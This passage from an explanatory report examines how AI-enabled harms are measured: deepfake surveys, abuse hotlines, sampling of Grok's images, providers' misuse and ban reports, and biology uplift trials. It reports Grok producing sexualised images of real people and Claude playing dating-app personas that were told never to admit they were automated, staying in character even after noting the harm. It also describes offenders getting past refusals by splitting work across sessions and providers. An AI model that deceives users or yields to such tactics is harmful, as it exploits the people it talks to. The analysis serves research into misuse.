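observed rate = true rate × share of victims who answer yes + (1 − true rate) × share of unaffected people who answer yes

Suppose every victim answers yes and 1% of unaffected people also answer yes, because they misread the question, clicked at random or mistook an ordinary edited photograph for a deepfake. If 2.2% of all respondents answer yes, the true rate is (2.2 − 1) ÷ 99, or about 1.2%. Among 10,000 respondents, 121 victims and 99 unaffected people would have answered yes. If 2% of unaffected people answered yes, the true rate would be about 0.2%.

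The same mistake matters little when measuring something common. If the observed rate were 20%, a 1% error would mean the true rate was about 19.2%.

The survey can also undercount victims. If no unaffected person answered yes but half of the victims did not know about the video or would not admit to it, an observed 2.2% would mean a true rate of 4.4%. These assumptions are all invented, but none is absurd, and they give true rates ranging from 0.2% to 4.4%. Umbach and colleagues give a margin of error of 1.8% to 2.6%, which accounts only for chance in who was sampled.

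Opt-in online surveys can have error rates well above 1%. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in one such survey whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, 12% of those under 30 said yes. YouGov also draws on panels of people who sign up to answer questions, but it removed bots and people who rushed, and it counted only respondents who said yes to an altered image, then to a video, then to a deepfake. These steps should have kept the error well below Pew's figure, but it would take a deliberate check to find out how far below.

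### Complaints to police and hotlines

Police statistics have long counted fraud without recording whether AI was involved. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave separate figures for AI in its report for 2025. AI was involved in about 22,000 of roughly a million complaints (about 2%), which accounted for about $893 million of nearly $21 billion in losses (about 4%).

The 2% figure depends on what complainants noticed and chose to mention. The average loss in the AI complaints was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This may be because AI makes fraud more profitable, or because people who lose a lot look harder at what happened and are more likely to discover the AI. The complaints alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

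Hotlines for child sexual abuse material have reported the most alarming numbers. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected for training AI models and found matches with abuse images already known to investigators. These finds were serious, but most were not AI-generated images, and they did not come from a million new offenders.

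Suppose nine companies each send a hotline 5,000 reports a year, for a total of 45,000. A tenth company then starts scanning its files and sends 400,000. The total rises almost tenfold in a year, even though the number of crimes has not changed. It would fall just as sharply if the tenth company finished its scan, or if several companies encrypted their services and could no longer see what users were sending. Readers could see what caused these changes if the hotline published its totals by company and separated AI-made images from known images in training data.

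The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, has a narrower count, but a better one because its analysts examine the material themselves. They found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Greater effort by the analysts could explain a doubling, but it is unlikely to explain a more than 200-fold increase, and real growth is more plausible because AI video improved so much that year. The count is good evidence that the problem grew quickly, but it isn't a rate, because nobody knows how much of the material in circulation the analysts see.

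### Sampling what a model posts in public

Most AI systems reply to users in private. Grok is unusual because X users can ask it for an image in a public thread and it replies there, so outsiders can sample its output.

In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers classified 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and scaled up the result, which implies that about 65% were sexualised. A random sample of 20,000 is enough to estimate a share that large to within a percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only about 100 images in the sample.

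*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) found that in about 3% of conversations where Grok made an image, a user had asked for sexual imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. The researchers used ten accounts to check Grok's page of replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had made an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as apparent cases. A human annotator reviewed all the flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person pictured gives 2.94%.

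Both results could be right. The campaign group counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised and did not look at what the user had requested, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues also started after X had responded to a public outcry by limiting image generation to paying users. Nobody has applied one definition to both periods, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from the definitions and how much from a real fall in abuse.

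The 3% figure is probably too low. Fontana and colleagues tested their model on 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged, and concluded that it missed very little. Their results correspond to about one missed case among the 100 conversations it had not flagged. At that rate, the model would have missed about 470 cases among the roughly 47,000 unflagged conversations in the full set, and the true share would be about 4%. One case in 100 is too little for a precise estimate, but it shows that a model can do well on such a test and still miss many cases when almost all the conversations are innocent. The share may also be too low because some images had disappeared, and X may have removed some of them for being abusive. If all 1,436 lost conversations had contained such images, the share would have been nearly 6%.

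How common the 1,526 cases appear also depends on the denominator. They are 3% of the conversations with images but less than 0.1% of all the conversations collected. The users behind them made up 4.2% of everyone who asked for an image. Nine people accounted for a fifth of the cases, which suggests that banning a few persistent users would have immediately reduced the number.

The victims in this sample also differ from those in the 2023 survey. About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women, whereas in the survey more men (9.4%) than women (6.6%) said that someone had altered an image of them. Public requests to Grok often target celebrities and online personalities, while a survey covers ordinary people and what happens among their acquaintances. In the survey's broader questions about image abuse, men were also more likely to say they found the experience funny or flattering, so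 some of them may have been reporting jokes between friends. Women may also be less likely to find out that someone has altered an image of them.

The claim that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic comes from *The State of Deepfakes*, a 2019 report by the Dutch company Deeptrace. Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of which were non-consensual pornography. The claim was reasonable for its time, when making a deepfake took some skill and most of the videos anyone could find were on websites devoted to pornographic deepfakes. The figure does not measure how many people were victims, and the count could not include videos that people sent privately. AI video has since become an ordinary tool for advertising, entertainment and fraud, so anyone who quotes the 96% today should give the year with it.

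### Why victims are missing from the figures

Counts based on complaints leave out abuse that nobody reports. In the 2023 survey, Umbach and colleagues found that 30.9% of people who had suffered any kind of image-based sexual abuse had told nobody, and another 14.3% had told only friends, family or someone else they trusted. A further 38.8% had reported it to the police, a safety agency, or a website or search engine, and the rest preferred not to say. These figures cover real photographs as well as altered ones, and nobody has shown that victims of AI-made images behave in the same way.

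In the earlier studies that Umbach and colleagues review, victims often stayed silent because they were embarrassed. Fear is another reason, since nearly half of the perpetrators were current or former partners. A victim who reports the image may have to show it to a police officer, and may worry that reporting it will provoke the person who made the image into sending it to others.

Many victims also have good reason to think reporting is useless. For every action the survey listed, more of those who took it called it unhelpful than helpful. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. X quickly removed the images reported for copyright violations, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported for lack of consent.

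Fraud victims stay silent for similar reasons. They may feel foolish, or fear that relatives will take control of their money. The national crime survey for England and Wales has found that fewer than one in seven frauds are reported to the police or the national reporting service. If victims of AI-enabled fraud are more ashamed than other victims, or less ashamed because a convincing fake seems a better excuse, AI's share of reported frauds will differ from its share of all frauds.

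Other victims report what happened without realising that AI was involved. Conversely, someone who has read a lot about deepfakes may blame AI for a call from a skilled human mimic. The word "purportedly" appears throughout Atherton's incident lists because news reports seldom establish how a video was made. Complaints and surveys also cannot count people who do not know that a sexual image of them exists.

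### A survey that would give a national rate

A government could do most of the work of producing a usable figure with methods that crime surveys already use. It would draw names or addresses at random from the whole population, so that people who join online panels did not dominate the sample. Respondents would answer the sensitive questions alone on a screen. Children would need a separate survey, with parental consent, a private setting and someone available to help.

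The sample has to be large. The ten-country survey had about 1,670 people in each country, so a measured national rate of 2.2% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 2.9%. A survey would need about 43,000 people each year to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2% between one year and the next. That is expensive, though adding a few questions to an existing national crime survey would cost far less than starting a new one.

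The questions should cover the past 12 months and ask what happened before asking about AI. For example, the survey could ask "Did anyone make or share a nude or sexual image of you that was not real?" rather than "Were you the victim of a deepfake?", which requires a technical judgement. In 2023, only 28% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography. Images and videos need separate questions, as do making, sharing and threatening. For fraud, the survey would ask whether the person lost money, how much, and whether they had seen or heard somebody who turned out to be an impostor. The wording should stay the same every year.

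Two additions would deal with the errors. The survey could ask about something that almost certainly happened to no one, as Pew did, to measure how many people say yes to anything. Interviewers could also go back to some of the people who said yes and some who said no, and ask for details. Statisticians could then correct the national rate if, for example, 1% of those who said no turned out to be victims, or a third of those who said yes turned out not to be.

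Asking about offending would also help. In the 2023 survey, 1.0% of adults admitted to making deepfake pornography, close to the 1.2% who said someone had made it of them. People lie about such things, but the maker of an image at least knows it exists. Asking makers how many people they had depicted would give a rough idea of how many victims never find out.

Whether AI was involved is the hardest thing to establish. Specialists could examine a random sample of the messages, videos and recordings that some victims keep, but most phone calls leave nothing to examine. Suppose 2% of adults lost money to an impostor on the phone last year, and 10% of those victims have a recording of a synthetic voice, 30% have a recording of a human voice, and 60% have no recording. The share of adults who lost money to a synthetic voice would then be between 0.2% and 1.4%, and surveying more people would not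 narrow that range.

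## What AI companies' records of banned users show

Fraud victims often can't tell whether AI was involved, but the company that supplied it can check its usage logs. The logs also contain failed attempts, which victims don't hear about, and sometimes material the offender meant to keep private. In October 2026 OpenAI concluded that a Russian group probably controlled a supposed Latin American think tank, because the group had used ChatGPT to write reports about staff pay and whom to hire and fire. The think tank's employees apparently did not know who they were working for (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

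No other evidence of misuse is this detailed. But only the companies can read the logs, and what they publish is a small selection.

### How a provider finds misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company usually handles suspected misuse. Leads come from detection tools that flag suspicious activity, staff who enforce the company's rules, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then review the activity to work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user was. They ban the accounts, use what they learned to improve safeguards, and share some findings with governments, other investigators and the public.

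Automated classifiers could not decide alone which accounts to ban, because misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are misusing a model, and a classifier flags 90% of them along with 1% of the innocent accounts. It would flag 900 offenders and 9,990 innocent accounts, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would deserve a ban. Raising the threshold for flagging an account would reduce the number of innocent accounts flagged but miss more offenders. Outsiders can't tell where a company has set this threshold, which affects every number it publishes about bans.

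### The 832 accounts

Anthropic went beyond case studies in June 2026. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these from a larger set of banned accounts because they knew enough about what the users had done to classify it.

They summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories, from scouting a target to damaging it. Most of the activity was preparation. About 69% of the users had Claude help them develop tools, nearly always malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had entered.

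Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential damage. Formulas for expected harm, such as the one Murray and colleagues use, multiply their factors instead, so the result is zero if any factor is zero.

The choice between adding and multiplying the three parts of the score matters for a user who clearly intends harm and gets Claude to build working malware, but has no known victim. If each part were worth a third of the points, this user could score about 67 with addition but would score zero with multiplication. Addition suits Anthropic's purpose because it wants to notice such a person before there is a victim. The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether an attack will succeed, and a score of 60 does not mean twice the expected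 harm of a score of 30. The November 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100, although most of its attempted break-ins failed.

The share of the accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work with less effort, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

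Better detection could explain much of the rise in the share of serious cases. For example, if 1,000 people misuse the model in each half-year, 300 of them in serious ways, investigators might document 100 of the serious users and 200 of the minor ones in the first half, so a third of their cases are serious. If they then get better at spotting serious misuse and document 255 of the 300 serious users in the second half, along with another 200 minor ones, the serious share rises to 56% even though nobody's behaviour has changed. The way Guru and colleagues chose accounts could have a similar effect, since a long, hands-on attack probably leaves more to describe than a few requests for a malicious script. The score also draws on Anthropic's classifiers, so a change in those could alter the ratings.

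Guru and colleagues have some supporting evidence. Between the two halves, requests to list the user accounts on a system, which usually imply that the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%, while requests for help with developing tools fell by 12%. These shifts fit their interpretation, but they come from the same selected accounts, and the typical user tried 16 techniques in both halves. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising share of serious cases can't establish that, because the share can rise while the total number of attackers falls.

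Next year's figures will be even harder to compare with these, because Anthropic has used the findings to update its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users more often. The share of high-risk accounts would therefore probably rise again even if attackers did nothing new.

### Harm that no single conversation reveals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers. Only one operation, a distillation case, involved the company's strongest models. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse".

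One of the fraud cases shows why misuse can be hard to find even for a company that has every message. An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of their members. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The apps advertised their members as human, and the personas had instructions never to admit that they were automated. Users paid for coins to keep matching and messaging.

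The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, and mixed them into the same feed. These workers handled video calls and followed users on social media, which made suspicious users more likely to believe that everyone in the feed was real. Other companies' models suggested replies for the workers and generated the profile pictures.

A reviewer reading one of the conversations would have seen someone flirting with a fictional character, which is an ordinary and permitted use of AI. The instructions given to Claude read like those of any companion app, and the conversation showed neither the payments nor the false advertising. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where the user had disclosed a serious illness, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character anyway. Investigators could see the fraud only when they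 combined evidence from the accounts, the apps and the developers' own documents.

The case could also be counted as one operation, 4,700 personas, 25,000 people deceived or 2.36 million messages. The 25,000 figure covers people who talked to a persona, some of whom may never have paid anything. The case would barely change a company's count of operations, but it might account for more messages than most of the company's other fraud.

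### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's reports also consist mainly of individual cases. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media posts criticising American data centres and tariffs. It does not give the number of accounts in either group, a total to compare them with, or an estimate of how many similar groups OpenAI missed.

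OpenAI rates the effect of influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Both June campaigns were in the lowest category, because they stayed on one platform and most of their posts got little or no response. The two operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, spread much further. Johnson reports that OpenAI rated the Russian think tank a five and an Iranian network of fake journalists a four, when few earlier campaigns had scored above a one or two.

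The evidence for those ratings came largely from outside the logs. OpenAI could see the Iranian operators writing articles, but it had to check news sites to learn that they had placed almost 100 of them in about a dozen outlets and that few readers had reacted. In the Russian case, the Bolivian government publicly denied a claim made in one of the group's fake audio clips. Two successful operations in one report do not establish a trend, because OpenAI may have chosen to write about its most important finds.

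Google looks at a wider range of evidence. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity involving Google's Gemini models, the group's own research, and investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out at hacked organisations. The November edition also covers the misuse of other companies' tools. The wider evidence helps Google notice attackers who avoid Gemini, but it makes a rate of misuse harder to define, because a total that combined hacked companies, Gemini accounts and pieces of malware would have no sensible denominator.

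Reports from different companies can at least support one another. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to deliver malware. Microsoft had described the same method two months earlier, which makes Anthropic's account of this campaign more credible.

The 69% of users who developed tools is a share of the 832 selected accounts, not of all Claude users. Guru and colleagues publish neither the number of active accounts nor an estimate of how many offenders they missed, so their data can't show what share of Claude's users misuse it for hacking.

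### Why the number of bans can rise

Even a company that published every ban would not be publishing a measure of misuse. Ignoring innocent customers banned by mistake:

bans = active accounts × share of accounts misusing the model × share of those the company catches

The table starts from an imaginary company with 10 million accounts and shows four ways for its bans to double.

| What happened | Active accounts | Share misusing the model | Share of those caught | Bans |
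|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 0.1% | 20% | 2,000 |
| More users | 20 million | 0.1% | 20% | 4,000 |
| More misuse per user | 10 million | 0.2% | 20% | 4,000 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 0.1% | 40% | 4,000 |
| More users, better detection, less misuse per user | 20 million | 0.05% | 40% | 4,000 |

A newspaper could report any of these as a doubling of AI misuse, even though in the last row the average user has become half as likely to misuse the model. The company could easily publish its number of active accounts, which would let readers rule out user growth as the explanation. The share of offenders it catches is much harder to supply, because the company does not know about the ones it missed.

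The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people banned. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, had used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts to pass its own customers' requests to Claude, so banning one organisation could add thousands to the total. In another case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. People who lose an account often open another. After one set of bans in May 2026, Anthropic found that the operator had returned within days. Banning the same person repeatedly can raise a company's count even if the company has become no better at finding offenders.

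Companies also change their rules, and not every ban is for a harmful act. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, for instance, and it banned some of the accounts in its September report for evading such regional limits. If it enforced those limits more strictly, the number of bans would rise without any increase in fraud or hacking.

A fall in bans is also hard to interpret, because offenders may have moved elsewhere. Employees of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, they switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker protections. Fable's records would suggest that its safeguards had worked, even though the total amount of misuse may not have changed.

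### What the logs leave out

A provider has no logs of what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. This may already limit what OpenAI can learn about Chinese influence campaigns, which OpenAI says favour Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves. Sometimes a provider can see its model being used to build a system but not how the finished system is used. One customer, probably a consultant in Mali, used Claude to help build the state intelligence service a surveillance system that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the customer, which ended Claude's part in the engineering, but the ban did not affect the finished system because it runs on local models.

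Providers have logs of resold access, but the logs list the wrong person as the user. Resellers open accounts with false names or stolen cards and pass along requests from customers the provider cannot identify. Criminals also steal the digital keys that companies use to pay for AI services. One criminal group used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and that work would have appeared under the victim's name in the provider's records. Demand for such access seems to be growing. Google found that the price of compromised AI accounts on underground markets more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

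Some business customers have agreements that the provider will keep none of their conversations. A hospital or law firm, for example, may have a duty to protect what it sends. A filter can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but investigators have nothing to read afterwards. In one of the biological cases in the September report, Anthropic found a research platform using a no-retention service to hide its users' requests.

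Offenders can also divide the work so that no single record looks alarming. An Iranian user building tools to spy on people inside Iran spread the work over 16 organisations, each with one user, and broke it into small web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the same user split the work across shorter sessions. Offenders can also hide the work by dividing it among AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that they may use different models at different stages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an earlier case in which the company caught a probably Russian operation using ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video generators.

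These gaps probably make banned users look less capable than offenders as a whole. Someone who states a criminal purpose under a traceable account is easy to catch, while a careful professional can use a reseller or run a model on their own computer. Nobody knows how large the difference is, and providers cannot measure it from their own logs.

### Studying usage without reading everyone's conversations

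Providers could learn more from the logs they have, but people tell chatbots about medical worries, business plans and private quarrels, and few would want company staff reading them. In December 2024, Anthropic described a partial solution called Clio. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a general description of each group. Clio discards groups with too few people or conversations, so that an unusual topic doesn't identify somebody. Analysts mostly see the groups and their sizes, such as a large group of conversations asking for help with web programming.

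This approach is good at finding patterns that look harmless in individual conversations. Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken its rules. A similar system might have detected the dating apps, because thousands of personas with the same instructions and the same refusal to make video calls would form a very odd group. But it would have had to cover the service Anthropic sells to software developers, whereas the first published Clio study examined a million conversations from the ordinary Claude website and app.

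Clio is much less useful for counting rare and serious misuse. If three people in a million ask for help with a weapon, its privacy rule may remove them from the results. The summaries can also repeat an offender's cover story, since the model may describe a request as security testing because the user called it that. The groups are good leads for investigators, but someone still has to check their contents.

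### A random audit that would give a rate

A company could estimate the prevalence of misuse by combining its bans with a check of a random sample of accounts it had not flagged. Suppose it has 10 million active accounts. Its classifiers flag 10,000 of them, and investigators confirm that 6,000 of those are misusing the model. Reviewers then examine 50,000 accounts drawn at random from the other 9.99 million and find 10 more offenders. That is 0.02% of the sample, which implies about 2,000 missed offenders among the 9.99 million.

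The total is then about 8,000 accounts, or 0.08% of all users, and the company is catching about 75% of offenders. Because of chance, 10 cases could turn up if the company had missed anywhere from about 960 to 3,700 offenders, so the share caught could be between 62% and 86%. That range is still far better than no estimate. Finding no cases would suggest that the company had missed no more than about 600 offenders.

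The reviewers would have to be extremely accurate. If they wrongly judged one innocent account in 10,000 to be malicious, they would find about five false offenders in the sample, half of the total in this example. At least two people should therefore judge every apparent case independently. Reviewers also need to see an account's whole history and any linked accounts, because someone who read single conversations would miss the dating apps. At ten minutes an account, the work would take more than 8,000 hours, or about a year for four people. The company could save time by having a model screen the sample first, but the audit would then miss any malicious accounts the model failed to flag.

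A better design would use more of those hours on accounts where misuse is likely. The company could group the unflagged accounts by classifier score, or by whether they use a coding agent, and examine a larger share of the riskier groups. It would weight each group's result by the group's share of all unflagged accounts. This works as long as every account, including those that look innocent, has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

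To measure a trend, the company would repeat the audit every six months with the same definition of misuse. It could also run its newest classifiers on any old logs it still has. If they found many serious offenders in the early 2025 logs whom the old classifiers had missed, better detection would account for part of the rise that Guru and colleagues reported. If they found few, the case that attackers' behaviour had changed would be much stronger.

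Privacy is the main difficulty, because most of the 50,000 people whose accounts were sampled would have done nothing wrong. Reviewers could work on a secure system with names removed, and the company would publish only totals. An outside auditor should draw the sample, or at least check how the company drew it, since a company that wanted a low figure could leave out its riskiest customers. The company should also publish the share of its traffic that leaves no readable log.

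The resulting rate would cover only one provider's accounts. Adding up several providers' rates would count the studio behind the dating apps more than once, unless the providers could recognise the same customer in one another's records.

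## What trials of AI help with biology have measured

So few people try to make biological weapons that surveys and usage logs are of little use for measuring how much AI could help them. Researchers instead run uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a difficult but harmless biological task with or without AI. In the largest laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main task than novices with only the internet. On computer-based tasks, largely the same models more than tripled novices' accuracy.

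### How an uplift study works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI. If volunteers could choose, the most capable might choose AI, and their success would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the AI.

The comparison group uses the internet without AI, which has become harder to arrange because search engines now put AI answers above their ordinary results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unauthorised AI use in the comparison group among the main threats to such trials. If AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, but a fifth of the comparison group use it anyway, that group would succeed 12% of the time. AI would then seem to raise the success rate by a factor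 of only 1.7. The guidelines also advise researchers to use one version of the model throughout, since an update during the trial changes what they are testing.

The proxy tasks in the largest trial included producing a virus that does not cause disease and cannot reproduce by itself.

Researchers also need to register the main outcome before the trial so that they can't pick the most striking measure afterwards. By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Researchers who compare two groups on 20 unrelated measures have a 64% chance of finding at least one such result even if AI makes no difference.

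### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial to follow this design. It took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with their filters for dangerous biology switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

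All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to groups, so the groups had the same preparation but different access to it. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with goals but no instructions, and had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

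The trial had five tasks. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The table shows how many people succeeded. The counts for individual tasks are calculated from percentages that Active Site published in a plain-language summary.

| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
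| Growing human cells (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |

The P-value for the main outcome was 0.759, meaning that if AI had no effect, at least four of the nine successful people would be in the AI group about 76% of the time by chance. The trial found no sign that AI helped people finish, but the result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate.

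Accounts of the trial differ over whether AI helped participants with cell culture (growing human cells) because Hong and colleagues analysed the results in two ways. Among everyone assigned to a group, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (P = 0.059), which is slightly above the 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 (79.7%) succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 (62.5%) without it (P = 0.025), which is below the threshold and therefore significant.

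The first analysis is more reliable because it keeps the groups that random assignment created. People who keep attending may differ from those who stop, and AI could affect who stops. There is little sign that it did here. The second analysis leaves out 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the other, and according to the published figures, two of those left out of each group had succeeded.

A bigger concern is that the researchers tested four tasks separately without requiring stronger evidence for each. They also used a one-sided test, which reaches significance more easily because it looks only for improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a P-value below 0.005 for claiming a new effect, and neither analysis comes close to that threshold. But the AI group also finished this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.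 AI probably did help with cell culture, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but under the model, the probability that AI helps at least a little is 86%.

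The AI group also got further through the work. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the other group had completed the step. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because the same people appear at every step, and anyone who reaches the sixth step of a task has also completed the first five. If one group happened to include a few more able people, it could be ahead at almost every step. An analysis that counts only the furthest step each person reached avoids this problem. It puts the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

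The researchers kept their registered main outcome but changed some details. For instance, they lowered the threshold for virus production after the trial ended, because the materials they had supplied made the original one unrealistic. They did not yet know who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

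### How many people a trial needs

The trial was too small to detect even a doubling of success on its main outcome. When planning it, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. But the tasks were much harder than they or the outside experts they surveyed had expected.

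Detecting a small difference between two low success rates takes many more people. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the approximate formula is:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. For a rise from 6% to 12%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0564 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0036, or about 350 people in each group. With the one-sided test the researchers used, the number falls to about 280, still far more than 77.

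Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it. With 77 people per group, doubling the odds would mean about nine successes instead of five, and luck can easily produce or hide a difference of four people. The trial was much better at detecting very large effects, with about a 90% chance of a significant result if AI had raised the success rate from 6% to 24%. It is therefore fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly increase what novices could do in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they made no difference.

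A trial with 350 people per group would need about 109,000 hours of supervised laboratory time if each person worked as long as participants did in Cambridge. Measuring an easier outcome would require fewer people. Detecting a 1.25-fold increase in success takes about 190 people per group if 55% of the comparison group succeed, but about 4,400 if only 6% do. But an easier outcome is less like the whole procedure, and someone who can grow cells may still be unable to do the rest.

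An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons and research laboratory, was too small to establish much. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common procedure with bacteria. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it succeeded. If AI had no effect, the AI group would still get at least three of the four successes about 26% of the time.

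After a second attempt, the AI group's total was four out of five. The paper reports a total of three for the other group, but the results it gives for each attempt add up to two. Experts helped volunteers who got stuck, which may also have narrowed the difference between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should not rely on statistical significance, because people vary too much and large trials are too difficult. They propose instead to record in detail where people get stuck and the model's responses. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speech kept giving volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Detailed records like these are a good way to learn why AI helps or fails, and they can suggest where safeguards would work. But a government that wants to know how much AI helps still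 needs a trial with enough people.

### Larger gains on a screen

Results have been very different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others were exercises that allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets. Four of the sets also had scores from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

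Novices' accuracy in the study rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is about 3.5 times as high. That is a large gain, but novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The study's best-known figure, 4.16 (with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the incorrect reading of this figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate.

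The evidence from these 57 people and eight sets of tasks is thinner than the numbers suggest. Ten people answered the questions in six of the sets, and they alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned to one or the other. A few participants also found questions from two public benchmarks online. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores do not show what they could have done with more time.

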